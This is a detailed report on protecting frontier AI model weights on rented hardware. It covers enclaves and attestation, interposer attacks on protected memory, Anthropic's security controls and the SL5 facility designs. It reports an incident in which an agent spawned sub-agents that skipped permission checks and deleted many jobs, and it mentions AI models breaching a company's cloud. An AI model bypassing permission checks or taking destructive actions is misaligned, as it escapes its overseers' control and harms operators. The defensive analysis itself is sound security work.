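### How the weights get unlocked

Confidential computing creates a protected region on the server, called an enclave. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the hypervisor and operating system never hold. It also stops other software from reading that memory and turns off the debugging tools that could reveal its contents.

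Before releasing any weights, the developer needs to know that the enclave is genuine and is running the right program. Attestation provides the evidence:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. It leaves the decryption key with a key service, a program that stores keys and releases them only under set conditions.
2. The provider's server starts the enclave. The hardware takes a measurement of the enclave's software, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one byte.
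3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves the enclave, can decrypt it.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and the public key.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with the version the developer approved. If both are correct, it encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it.
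6. The enclave recovers the decryption key and uses it to decrypt the weights.

The provider's software carries these messages but can't read the key inside them. Someone who copies the weights from storage gets only encrypted data. They could keep it and try to steal the key or break the encryption later, but the model may be out of date by then.

### Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design

Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, worked with Anthropic on a design for running models this way and published it in June 2025. The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the server's operating system, the network and the storage. This assumption is sensible for a tenant, because someone else controls all of those.

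The program inside the enclave only loads and runs models and contains no secrets, so the developer can let the cloud provider and even customers read its source code to check that it doesn't leak anything. But whoever compiles the source code could secretly add something. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a build process that always produces an identical program from the same source code, so each party can build the program itself and compare. The machines that build it still need strong protection, since an attacker who controlled them could put malicious code where the weights are readable.

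The developer also has to decide where to run the key service.

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Easy to set up, and may already support enclaves | The provider, or anyone who takes over the developer's cloud account, may be able to decrypt the weights |
| A machine the developer controls elsewhere | An intruder in the cloud account can't change its rules | The developer has to build it securely and protect its connection to the enclave |
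| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, and some enclaves have no permanent storage for the key |

The most convenient option, using the provider's key service, loses much of the benefit. An intruder with a stolen administrator login could change the service's rules to let themselves decrypt the weights, without attacking the enclave. Attackers exploit the same weakness elsewhere in the cloud with forged tokens and stolen credentials. RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require the third option, because they call for a key that the enclave creates and stores.

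Wherever it runs, the key service should log every use of the key. For an especially dangerous model, the developer could keep the service offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights. The developer also has to withdraw approval from old versions of the enclave program, or the key service will keep giving the key to a version with a known flaw.

The design covers only inference. An unprotected backup or an unencrypted copy left over from training would defeat it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying such copies once the model is ready or training the model inside enclaves too. With enclave training, even the developer's own staff might never have direct access to the weights. The paper sets out principles and does not describe how Anthropic serves Claude.

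### What accelerators protect

An enclave on a server's main processor cannot protect the weights by itself, because they have to move to an accelerator. Some accelerators have their own protected region and can receive the weights encrypted. If an accelerator lacks this feature, a provider can connect it to the processor's enclave and block all other software from using the accelerator. The weights then travel unencrypted between the two chips, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight".

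Nvidia's H100 and later accelerators have a confidential mode. In this mode, the hardware encrypts both the link between the processor and the accelerator and the NVLink connections between accelerators, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The accelerator releases the keys for these links only after the attestation checks succeed.

Accounts differ on whether this mode also encrypts the accelerator's own memory. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential services on a cluster, describes Nvidia's memory encryption as covering this memory. Jain and colleagues say that the accelerator only controls who may read it, and that the weights in it stay unencrypted because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Their account is probably right, because they give a reason for it and it fits Pattern Labs and Anthropic's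 description of accelerators that keep decrypted data in private memory.

If so, someone who connected a probe to the accelerator's memory could read the weights even in confidential mode. This would be harder than probing a server's main memory, which comes on removable modules, because the high-bandwidth memory on most large accelerators is sealed into the same package as the chip.

The protection also has a size limit. Jain and colleagues say the largest system it covers is Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which fills one rack. Confidential mode doesn't encrypt traffic between racks, and one machine without the feature breaks the protection for the whole group. Confidential mode therefore suits inference, where a copy of the model may fit in a single rack, better than a training run across thousands of chips.

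Cost is another obstacle. Jain and colleagues cite delays of roughly 10% to 20% from confidential computing and say that most inference runs without it. If a developer had to buy that much extra computing to compensate, $1 billion of inference would cost another $100 million to $200 million.

Anthropic also runs Claude on chips from Amazon and Google, so Nvidia's features can protect only some copies of the weights. A thief would presumably target the least protected copy.

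### Who the developer still has to trust

With an enclave, a developer no longer has to trust the provider's hypervisor or operating system, but must still trust the chip maker, which designs the protection and supplies the secret keys that attestation signatures depend on. Someone who stole those keys could make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. The developer must also trust whoever signs the firmware, because a bad update could weaken the protection, as well as the people who can change the key service's rules and those who build the enclave program.

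Chip makers' designs can fail even against attacks they were meant to stop. Tom's Hardware describes the Fabricked attack, which could let a malicious cloud host silently read memory protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, a technology that turns whole virtual machines into enclaves. The host could also forge attestation reports. The attack worked through the motherboard's firmware, which AMD's design treats as untrusted because the cloud provider controls it.

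Another limit of attestation is that it shows which software is running, but not necessarily which server it is running on. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could exploit this to redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the customer noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. The finding concerns customers' data, but a developer should check whether its key service relies on the same kind of connection before trusting it with a model.

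### Physical attacks on protected memory

Intel and AMD don't promise to stop attackers who can physically tamper with a server. Since 2025 researchers have demonstrated four such attacks, each using an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. The attacks affect AMD's SEV-SNP and two Intel technologies: SGX, which protects individual programs, and TDX, which protects whole virtual machines.

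| Attack | Technologies affected | Memory type | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under $50 | Broke the protection of encrypted memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; indirectly, Nvidia's confidential mode | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted secret keys, including attestation keys |
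| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $200 | On TDX, read and changed protected memory and faked the launch measurement |

eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* gives the costs of the first two attacks. Both worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, so a developer on newer machines could have ignored them at first. TEE.fail, which followed within weeks, works on servers with DDR5. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three generations of Intel server processors as affected, up to the Xeon 6.

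TEE.fail matters most for AI because it undermines the confidential mode of Nvidia's accelerators. An accelerator in this mode relies on the main processor's enclave to attest to the system as a whole, and TEE.fail can steal the keys used to sign that attestation without breaking into the accelerator itself. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that attackers could then run AI workloads with no protection. A key service that accepted a forged attestation might release the key to a model's weights.

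DDRop, published in September 2026 by researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, went further because it could be used to tamper with protected data as well as steal them. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The researchers demonstrated some results, including reading a victim's memory, only in TDX's default mode.

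The weakness comes from a design compromise. Cloud servers have so much memory that chip makers left out a guarantee called freshness. Without it, the processor can decrypt data in memory but can't check whether the data is the latest version. Because the weakness is in the design, a provider can't fix it as quickly as an ordinary software bug.

The attacks are cheap and quick, but brief physical access to a server is not enough to carry them out. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that TEE.fail takes about three minutes and that the attacker must also have compromised the core of the server's operating system. DDRop likewise requires control of the server's software. These were research demonstrations, and none extracted a frontier model's weights.

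AMD and Intel responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that physical tampering is outside their threat model, the set of attacks a product is designed to resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company does not plan to mitigate TEE.fail. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about Battering RAM. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Intel advised customers to keep servers in secure physical environments and to use cloud providers that offer independent physical security.

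AMD sometimes fixes flaws outside its threat model. In December 2025 it released firmware updates for a different flaw that also required physical access, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. This suggests the companies may fix such flaws when practical, but a developer can't count on it.

### Why the building still matters

Intel and AMD say that their enclaves don't protect against physical attacks, which is a serious problem for a developer that wants to meet RAND's higher security levels. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, SL4 and SL5 call for enclaves that include this protection. Turning on confidential computing therefore doesn't meet the requirement, and the developer has to rely on locks, guards and vetted staff for physical protection, all of which the host usually supplies on rented hardware.

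The people best placed to carry out a physical attack often work for the host or its suppliers. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers named rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, law enforcement, and anyone who could tamper with memory modules during manufacturing or shipping. Tampering during shipping is plausible, since thieves already intercept shipments of AI hardware.

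Confidential computing still makes theft considerably harder. TEE.fail and DDRop require both control of a server's software and physical access to the machine. A hacker in another country who takes over the software still lacks physical access, and a technician with physical access usually doesn't control the software, so either would need an accomplice. But the provider as an organisation has both. Enclaves therefore protect well against outside hackers and employees acting alone, but poorly against a theft ordered by the provider's own executives, the case Habryka raised about Anthropic's hosts.

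A developer can reduce the danger by having its key service release keys only to specific machines it knows it rents. An attacker could then not get the weights with attestation keys stolen from a server elsewhere. The developer can also watch for unexplained shutdowns, because an attacker normally has to switch a server off to fit a board between its processor and memory. But hardware in a frontier-scale cluster fails so often that one more shutdown may not attract much attention. The key service could refuse to trust any server that someone has opened until a second person has inspected it.

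### Scrambling the weights with CloakLM

Jain and colleagues built CloakLM, software that scatters weights around an accelerator's memory, to defend against attackers who get a raw copy of that memory or eavesdrop on the link to the accelerator. They measured how well it worked against two published attacks.

In the first test, they copied an accelerator's memory and tried to rebuild the model from the copy. They rebuilt as much as 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time with it.

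The difference comes from the number of possible arrangements. Normally an attacker has only a few large pieces to put in order. CloakLM cut the share of weights stored in neighbouring memory blocks from more than 90% to less than 3%. If *n* blocks can be in any order, there are

*n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 2 × 1

possible arrangements. At 2 megabytes a block, 64 megabytes is 32 blocks, and 32! is about 2.6 × 10³⁵. No computer could try them all. But an attacker who found a way to tell which blocks belonged together wouldn't have to, and Jain and colleagues accept that determined attackers may eventually get around the defence.

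The second test simulated an eavesdropper on the link while a small yes-or-no classifier loaded. The eavesdropper's reconstructed copy was about 90% accurate without CloakLM and 50% accurate with it, which is no better than chance. CloakLM also slows copying by filling the link with harmless traffic. Extracting 48 gigabytes took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds, which gives the operator a little more time to react.

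CloakLM had no measurable effect on the speed of a running model. Each reshuffle of the memory took between 1.5 and 3 seconds, and overall performance stayed stable with one reshuffle every 1,500 processing steps. CloakLM added about 9 seconds to the startup time of a model with 8 billion weights and 36 seconds for one with 30 billion. If the delay grows in proportion to model size, a model with a trillion weights would take about 20 minutes longer to start. That matters little for a service that runs for weeks, but it could be a nuisance when a developer needs extra capacity quickly.

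These results come from models far smaller than frontier models, run on accelerators with 46 gigabytes of memory each. CloakLM also needs a hypervisor that the tenant can trust, so it can't replace confidential computing. Jain and colleagues intend the two to be used together.

### Building a safe for the weights

A more ambitious idea is to design hardware from the start to resist physical tampering. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what would do most for AI security. A "tamper-proof secure weight module", specialised hardware to protect weights from theft or misuse, came eighth in importance, and using confidential computing to protect weights and other key components came fourth.

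The ranking reflects the opinions of a small group, so the gap between fourth and eighth may not mean much. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) helped design the interviews and sells security services to AI companies. Gekker and colleagues disclose this and list several recommendations that could bring Irregular more business, but the weight module isn't one of them. RAND also had independent reviewers check whether commercial interests had influenced the paper.

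Banks and cloud companies already keep encryption keys in tamper-resistant modules, some of which erase the keys if anyone opens the case. Protecting a model this way would be much harder, because a key is tiny and seldom has to leave the module, while an accelerator has to read a model's weights constantly. If the module only stored the weights and passed them to an ordinary accelerator, an attacker could attack the accelerator instead.

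A useful module would therefore probably have to enclose the accelerators, their memory and the links between them. It would also have to let out a lot of heat. Technicians couldn't open it to replace a failed part, so the operator might have to swap the whole unit, which would be expensive in a cluster where parts fail every day.

In return, the module could protect a developer from the people who run the building, which today's enclaves don't do. It could also enforce an egress limit in hardware, because all data would have to leave through a few connections that the designers control. The developer would still have to trust the company that made the module and everyone who handled it before it was sealed.

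## What AI developers say their security can withstand

Until someone builds a tamper-resistant module for weights, developers have to rely on more ordinary controls. Anthropic describes its own in its February and August 2026 risk reports.

The reports centre on a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which Anthropic applies to models that could significantly help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. In February these models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but not the smaller Haiku 4.5. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and is separate from RAND's SL3.

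### Ten controls

In the February report, Anthropic sorts possible attacks on ASL-3 weights into six categories: attacks on employees' devices, attacks through suppliers, physical attacks, compromise of cloud infrastructure, privilege escalation (an intruder gaining more authority than they started with), and moving data out. It then lists ten "notable" controls.

| Control | What it does | Where it acts |
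|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Slow large transfers out of sensitive environments | Network |
| Two-person approval | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights | Staff access |
| Software allowlist | Lets only pre-approved programs run | Employees' devices |
| Hardware security keys | Stop fake login pages from capturing a usable login | Staff access |
| Device authorisation | Lets only approved company devices log in to systems that hold weights | Employees' devices |
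| Cloud storage restrictions | Block anyone from writing weights to outside storage | Cloud accounts |
| Hourly re-authentication | Makes users of powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour | Cloud accounts |
| Network segmentation | Keeps an intruder in a less sensitive system from moving to a more sensitive one | Network |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual activity | Anthropic's infrastructure |
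| Network source rules | Reject sensitive requests from unapproved networks | Cloud accounts |

Most of these controls guard against stolen logins, infected laptops and dishonest or careless employees. This priority is sensible because the intruders at Microsoft and Hugging Face relied on stolen keys and credentials. Someone who stole an Anthropic engineer's cloud password would also need an approved device, an approved network and a colleague's consent to access the weights.

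None of the ten listed measures is a physical control, although physical attack is one of the six categories. None uses confidential computing or directly restricts a technician at Amazon or SpaceX who can already reach a server. Anthropic doesn't present the list as complete, so it may have such protections and prefer not to describe them. But a reader can learn very little from the list about how well the weights are protected from the companies that host them.

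Anthropic says it has tried to align the programme broadly with SOC 2, ISO 27001 and the AI management standard ISO 42001, which is a weaker claim than having passed audits against them. Earlier versions of its safety policy listed specific controls required at each level, but the company dropped the lists because it found them too rigid. Their removal makes it easier to adopt better defences but leaves outsiders without a checklist to hold the company to.

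### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop most attackers who don't work for a state. The February report excludes:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example by recruiting an insider
- about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about
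- "sophisticated insiders".

An insider counts as "sophisticated" because of their access to systems that process weights, not because of their skill, so a junior engineer could qualify. Anthropic and its critics have disagreed about how many of a host's staff the term covers.

Anthropic describes its exclusion of state attackers in two ways that don't quite match. One passage excludes state programmes that single out the company, and another excludes states with capabilities such as new zero-day attacks. If a state targeted Anthropic using only stolen passwords and known flaws, which is mostly how Salt Typhoon got into telecoms carriers, the attack would be out of scope under the first passage but apparently not under the second. This ambiguity is serious because state hackers regularly target the companies that host Anthropic's models.

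Because of these exclusions, Anthropic could also meet its ASL-3 standard and still fall short of RAND's SL3 in one respect. SL3 covers insiders, whereas ASL-3 does not cover employees who can get access to the relevant systems.

In its August report, Anthropic kept the exclusions for sophisticated insiders and for states with new zero-day attacks. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security content, Anthropic says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the higher bar. The admission about itself is credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. Its claim about other developers is weaker evidence because it presumably can't inspect their systems.

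The models behind these protections are becoming more valuable. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August report revealed an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which Anthropic was then offering only to invited users. thezvi thinks the internal model's theft would be "extremely bad" and objects that Anthropic still leaves state attackers out of scope. Keeping a model internal reduces the number of sites that need a copy, but a thief who wants the best model has more reason to attack the sites that have one.

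### Why the task is getting harder

According to a summary by ai.rud.is, Anthropic gives several reasons in the August report to expect that weights will become harder to protect. One is that it is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies in maturity. Each new host has its own control plane, staff, buildings and suppliers, and the weights are only as safe as they are at the least secure host that holds them.

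This complicates Jason Clinton's 2025 assurance that Anthropic applied the same standard in every cloud. Anthropic can hold every provider to one standard, but a company that has run a cloud for 20 years will probably meet it more easily than one that has just opened its first large site. Anthropic hasn't publicly ranked its providers, so outsiders can't tell which ones it had in mind.

Another reason is that AI models are improving faster than defences, which makes attackers more capable. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). It suggests that RAND's attacker classes, which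 date from 2024, may now understate what a small team can do. It doesn't show that the researchers could have stolen a model, because getting into a company's systems is not the same as reaching its weights.

The last reason is that Anthropic is making its models harder to exploit in other ways. It checks customers more carefully, limits their option to have no records kept of their requests, and tries to stop others from training models on Claude's answers (distillation). As these routes become harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. Someone who wants Claude without its safeguards has less to gain from theft while they can easily get around the safeguards.

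### Anthropic's plans

Anthropic also publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of planned safety work with target dates. On 19 October 2026, the company added data-centre physical security and platform security to it. It said both matter more as it builds more of its own data centres and uses more "bare-metal" servers, which run without a provider's hypervisor. Both are part of a wider effort to harden its systems against theft and sabotage, and the company aims to finish a strong majority of the planned improvements by 1 July 2027.

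Anthropic has built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, including environments cut off from outside networks. It spent most of the effort measuring how much this would slow people down, and says it did not focus on equally strong physical controls. The prototype is therefore better evidence of how much network isolation slows work than of whether the isolation would withstand an attacker inside the building.

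In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, by which time it thinks powerful AI may exist. In October, it said it planned to run inference in isolated environments in the near future. Its view seems to have changed, though the two statements may be compatible, because a server that only answers requests needs fewer outside connections than a research team does.

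In a separate project, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether its service's answers come from a specific set of weights. To support this check, the company began digitally signing all its internal traffic in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Anthropic has already found one rare, harmless fault through these signatures. The check could detect that someone had swapped or altered a model on a host's servers. It wouldn't detect copying. It also wouldn't detect sabotage during training, because it would treat the sabotaged weights as correct.

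In its roadmap, Anthropic says it will keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are now but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

### Other developers' commitments

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the safety policies published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI set capability thresholds. These are points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. METR found commitments on the security of model weights in 11 of the policies it had compared by August 2025.

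METR also warns that the policies differ substantially despite their common elements. Two developers can both promise to secure their weights, one against criminals and the other against a foreign intelligence service. A promise tied to a threshold may not apply yet, so it is weaker evidence of today's security than a list of controls already in use.

A security commitment is most useful for rented hardware if it specifies whether it covers every site that holds a copy of the model, including those of cloud partners and colocation operators, whether it treats the host's technicians as attackers or trusted insiders, and who checks that it is met. Anthropic's reports partly address the first point by including cloud compromise among the attacks considered, but they leave much of the rest unclear.

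Developers are also hiring people who know how states spy. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The chief executive of the intelligence company Strider says that large technology companies are now targets "in the same way" as countries. Experienced staff should help a developer recognise a spying operation against it, but they can't post guards or rewrite firmware at a host's facility unless the developer's contract with the host allows it.

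### The reviews reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale (reported in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

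Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considers that level well below what a developer needs to defend against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

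Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable. Outsiders can't see many of the measures RAND lists for SL3, such as how narrowly a company limits the software that can read its weights. A reviewer without access could miss good controls and rate the company too low, or miss a badly configured server and rate it too high. The public also can't check which measures the reviewers thought were missing, because the rating comes from anonymous sources.

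But the rating fits what Anthropic says about itself. ASL-3 doesn't cover insiders whom SL3 should stop, and Anthropic has said it can't yet stop the most capable states. The dispute seems to be mainly over how close the company is to SL3, since neither side claims it has reached SL4. The rating for OpenAI relies more on the anonymous sources and Rosen. OpenAI's own models also breached its cloud in July, which adds some support.

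EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the rating applies to each company as a whole. It therefore doesn't show whether Claude is safer on Amazon's servers than on SpaceX's, or how much of the weakness comes from the hosts.

Rosen says better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these steps could slow the development of new models. That gives each developer a reason to wait for its competitors to go first. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise, which would help with attacks that a company can't learn about on its own.

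### What the lack of a confirmed theft can show

No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone stole a frontier model's weights from a data centre. RAND knew of one permanent leak by 2024, but it didn't necessarily involve theft from a data centre, because someone with permission to download a model can pass it on.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely the public would be to hear of a theft. Let *p* be the probability, before considering the lack of news, that a theft has happened, and *q* the chance that the public would know about it by now. Given that there is no such news, the probability becomes

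*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

Suppose *p* is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the public would hear of 90% of thefts, the lack of news reduces the probability to about 1%. If it would hear of 30%, the probability falls only to about 7%.

Several incidents suggest that *q* is on the low side, because developers didn't detect them promptly or only learned of them by luck:

- In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to its models, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. The route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights.
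- An Anthropic employee outside the company's AI monitoring set an agent to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources. It started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. ai.rud.is reports that the deletions, not the monitoring, exposed the problem. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to check. It has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents.
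- In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office says that the earliest of a series of incidents in the company's model evaluations, in April 2026, went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

None of these was a theft of weights, and the alarms around weights may be better. But a state that stole a model would have strong reason to copy the files quietly and leave the jobs running. It might also keep the model for its own use, in which case no suspicious copy would appear on the market.

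However, Anthropic itself disclosed the first two incidents, along with other embarrassing mistakes, so developers don't hide everything. Its risk reports also don't cover everything it tells the authorities. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements, including those of California's frontier AI transparency law, in separate documents, so a government could know of an incident that the public doesn't.

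Redactions limit what outsiders can learn even from a candid report. In the August report, Anthropic withheld caveats on six of its ten controls without saying which six, according to ai.rud.is. In February, it had marked only the two-person approval control as partly redacted. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold such details, since a list of exceptions would help an attacker decide where to start, but outsiders could use the same details to tell whether a control works at every host or only at some.

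An independent reviewer could read the withheld passages without publishing them. METR has already done this for another part of Anthropic's February report, on the risks of automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version that included five passages missing from the public one, and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. A similar review of weight security would also need access to the hosts, because Anthropic can't answer every question about buildings and controllers that other companies run.

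## Hardened facilities and the rules that could require them

Outside reviewers placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. In 2026 two teams published designs for facilities that would reach SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states. Both designs lack much of the sharing and convenience that make rented computing attractive.

### The SL5 standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft describes 43 controls in 10 families, ranging from door locks to staff vetting. Contributors included Jason Clinton of Anthropic and the security chiefs of OpenAI and Fluidstack, though they don't necessarily endorse it. The group's team includes Philip Reiner, chief executive of the security think tank IST, according to IST's *The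 Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

The draft covers only work that a developer must start years ahead, such as constructing buildings, influencing chip designs and developing a vetted workforce. It supplements NIST's catalogue of security controls. Unlike RAND's 2024 measures for protecting model weights, it also aims to prevent tampering and shutdowns.

Thiergart and colleagues consider an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion. They expect the standard to matter most to a company whose AI systems do nearly all of its research. Such a company would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it would lose less by cutting the model off from the outside world.

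The design places closed areas, called Weight Enclaves, inside an outer SL5 Network. The SL5 Network can link several data centres and offices, but it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The Weight Enclaves hold the machines that work directly with the weights. They are separate physical networks, not the protected processor regions of confidential computing. Each Weight Enclave stays within one building and runs only code that the developer has tested and digitally signed. Researchers and AI models try out new code in the outer network.

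Hardware limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, even if nobody notices the theft. Thiergart and colleagues leave each developer to set the limit. If a model takes up *S* bytes, a thief can compress it by a factor of *c*, and the developer wants the theft to take at least *T* seconds, the limit is

*r* = *S* / (*c* × *T*).

For the illustrative 2-terabyte model, 16-fold compression and a delay of two years, that is about 2,000 bytes per second, or 170 megabytes a day. It would cover ten pages of text a day for about 5,700 people, or only about 900 if the thief could compress the model 100-fold.

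A research company might be able to work within that limit, but AI agents can write far more than people. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending out only high-level experiment plans for weaker models to execute.

Splitting a training run between buildings becomes very hard, because the sites could no longer exchange terabytes of corrections over a network every minute. Staff would have to carry encrypted drives between them instead. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some training could work with one exchange a day.

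A developer also can't serve the public from a network with no outside connections. To release a model to customers, it has to put copies in less protected data centres, and a thief would presumably target those instead. The standard therefore suits a model that the developer keeps internal, such as the one Anthropic disclosed in August.

### Rooms, staff and chips

All equipment on the SL5 Network must be in "Red Zones", which follow the construction rules for US intelligence agencies' secure rooms. A Red Zone has unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, and people enter through interlocking doors. It has no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Where sensitive material is in the open, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

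Racks in a Weight Enclave need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels. Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten, so the share of the signal's power that escapes is

10^(−100/10) = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one ten-billionth. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether racks need the full amount.

The standard sorts staff into five levels by what they can access. Only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Keeping two people in each zone around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees, not counting holiday cover. Someone from the top level must escort visiting technicians at all times. As Microsoft's digital escorts showed, an escort helps only if they understand the technician's work.

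These measures remove hostile neighbours and any outside control plane, and they stop unvetted technicians from working alone. Suppliers and carriers still pose a risk. The standard calls for developers to inspect critical hardware, for example with X-rays, and to use several suppliers where they can. It also requires traffic between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

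Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that much remains unproven. They don't know whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by the most capable states. They also question how much staff monitoring California and Illinois law would allow. Outside data must be held in an isolated area for screening, but current methods can't reliably catch data that a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt a model.

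Suitable chips may not arrive in time either. The standard calls for accelerators that protect model weights from the host server and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still rely on the server's main processor for some of this protection, and their security claims exclude physical attacks. Developers have to persuade chip makers to add such features before a design is final, which happens years before delivery.

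Finally, the developer's own security chief or site manager certifies the building. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance. It probably gives less assurance than an outside assessment would, even one the developer pays for.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower facility, also meant for SL5, that runs finished models. The design divides the system into partitions so that an intruder in one can't freely reach the others.

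It also uses data diodes, which are links that physically carry data in only one direction. A typical diode is a fibre-optic cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Requests can enter through it, but nothing can leave the same way. Answers must therefore leave over a separate link, and because an intruder could hide pieces of the weights in them, that link needs a speed limit or strict checks.

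RAND wants mathematical proofs that the most important components follow their specifications, including the rules for passing data between partitions. Such proofs get harder as a component does more, which is one reason to leave out every feature the facility doesn't need. Like Amazon's proofs for its hypervisor, the proofs hold only if their assumptions about the hardware are correct.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) appears to describe the same project, and Comer works at RAND. The design has custom equipment with fixed software, no networking (presumably in the ordinary two-way sense), restricted deliveries and very few people on site. Comer and Young think adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside". If they are right, developers can't reach SL5 by negotiating better terms for an ordinary cloud. But their evidence comes from a design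 exercise, not a comparison of working sites.

The drawback is that the service can be slow or intermittent and is hard to change. If someone finds a flaw in the software, the operator can't send out a repair overnight as a large cloud provider would, but the flaw is harder to exploit because an attacker has no ordinary network connection to use. RAND accepts that these constraints rule out most uses and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

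| | SL5 standard | RAND's inference data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Work it supports | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models |
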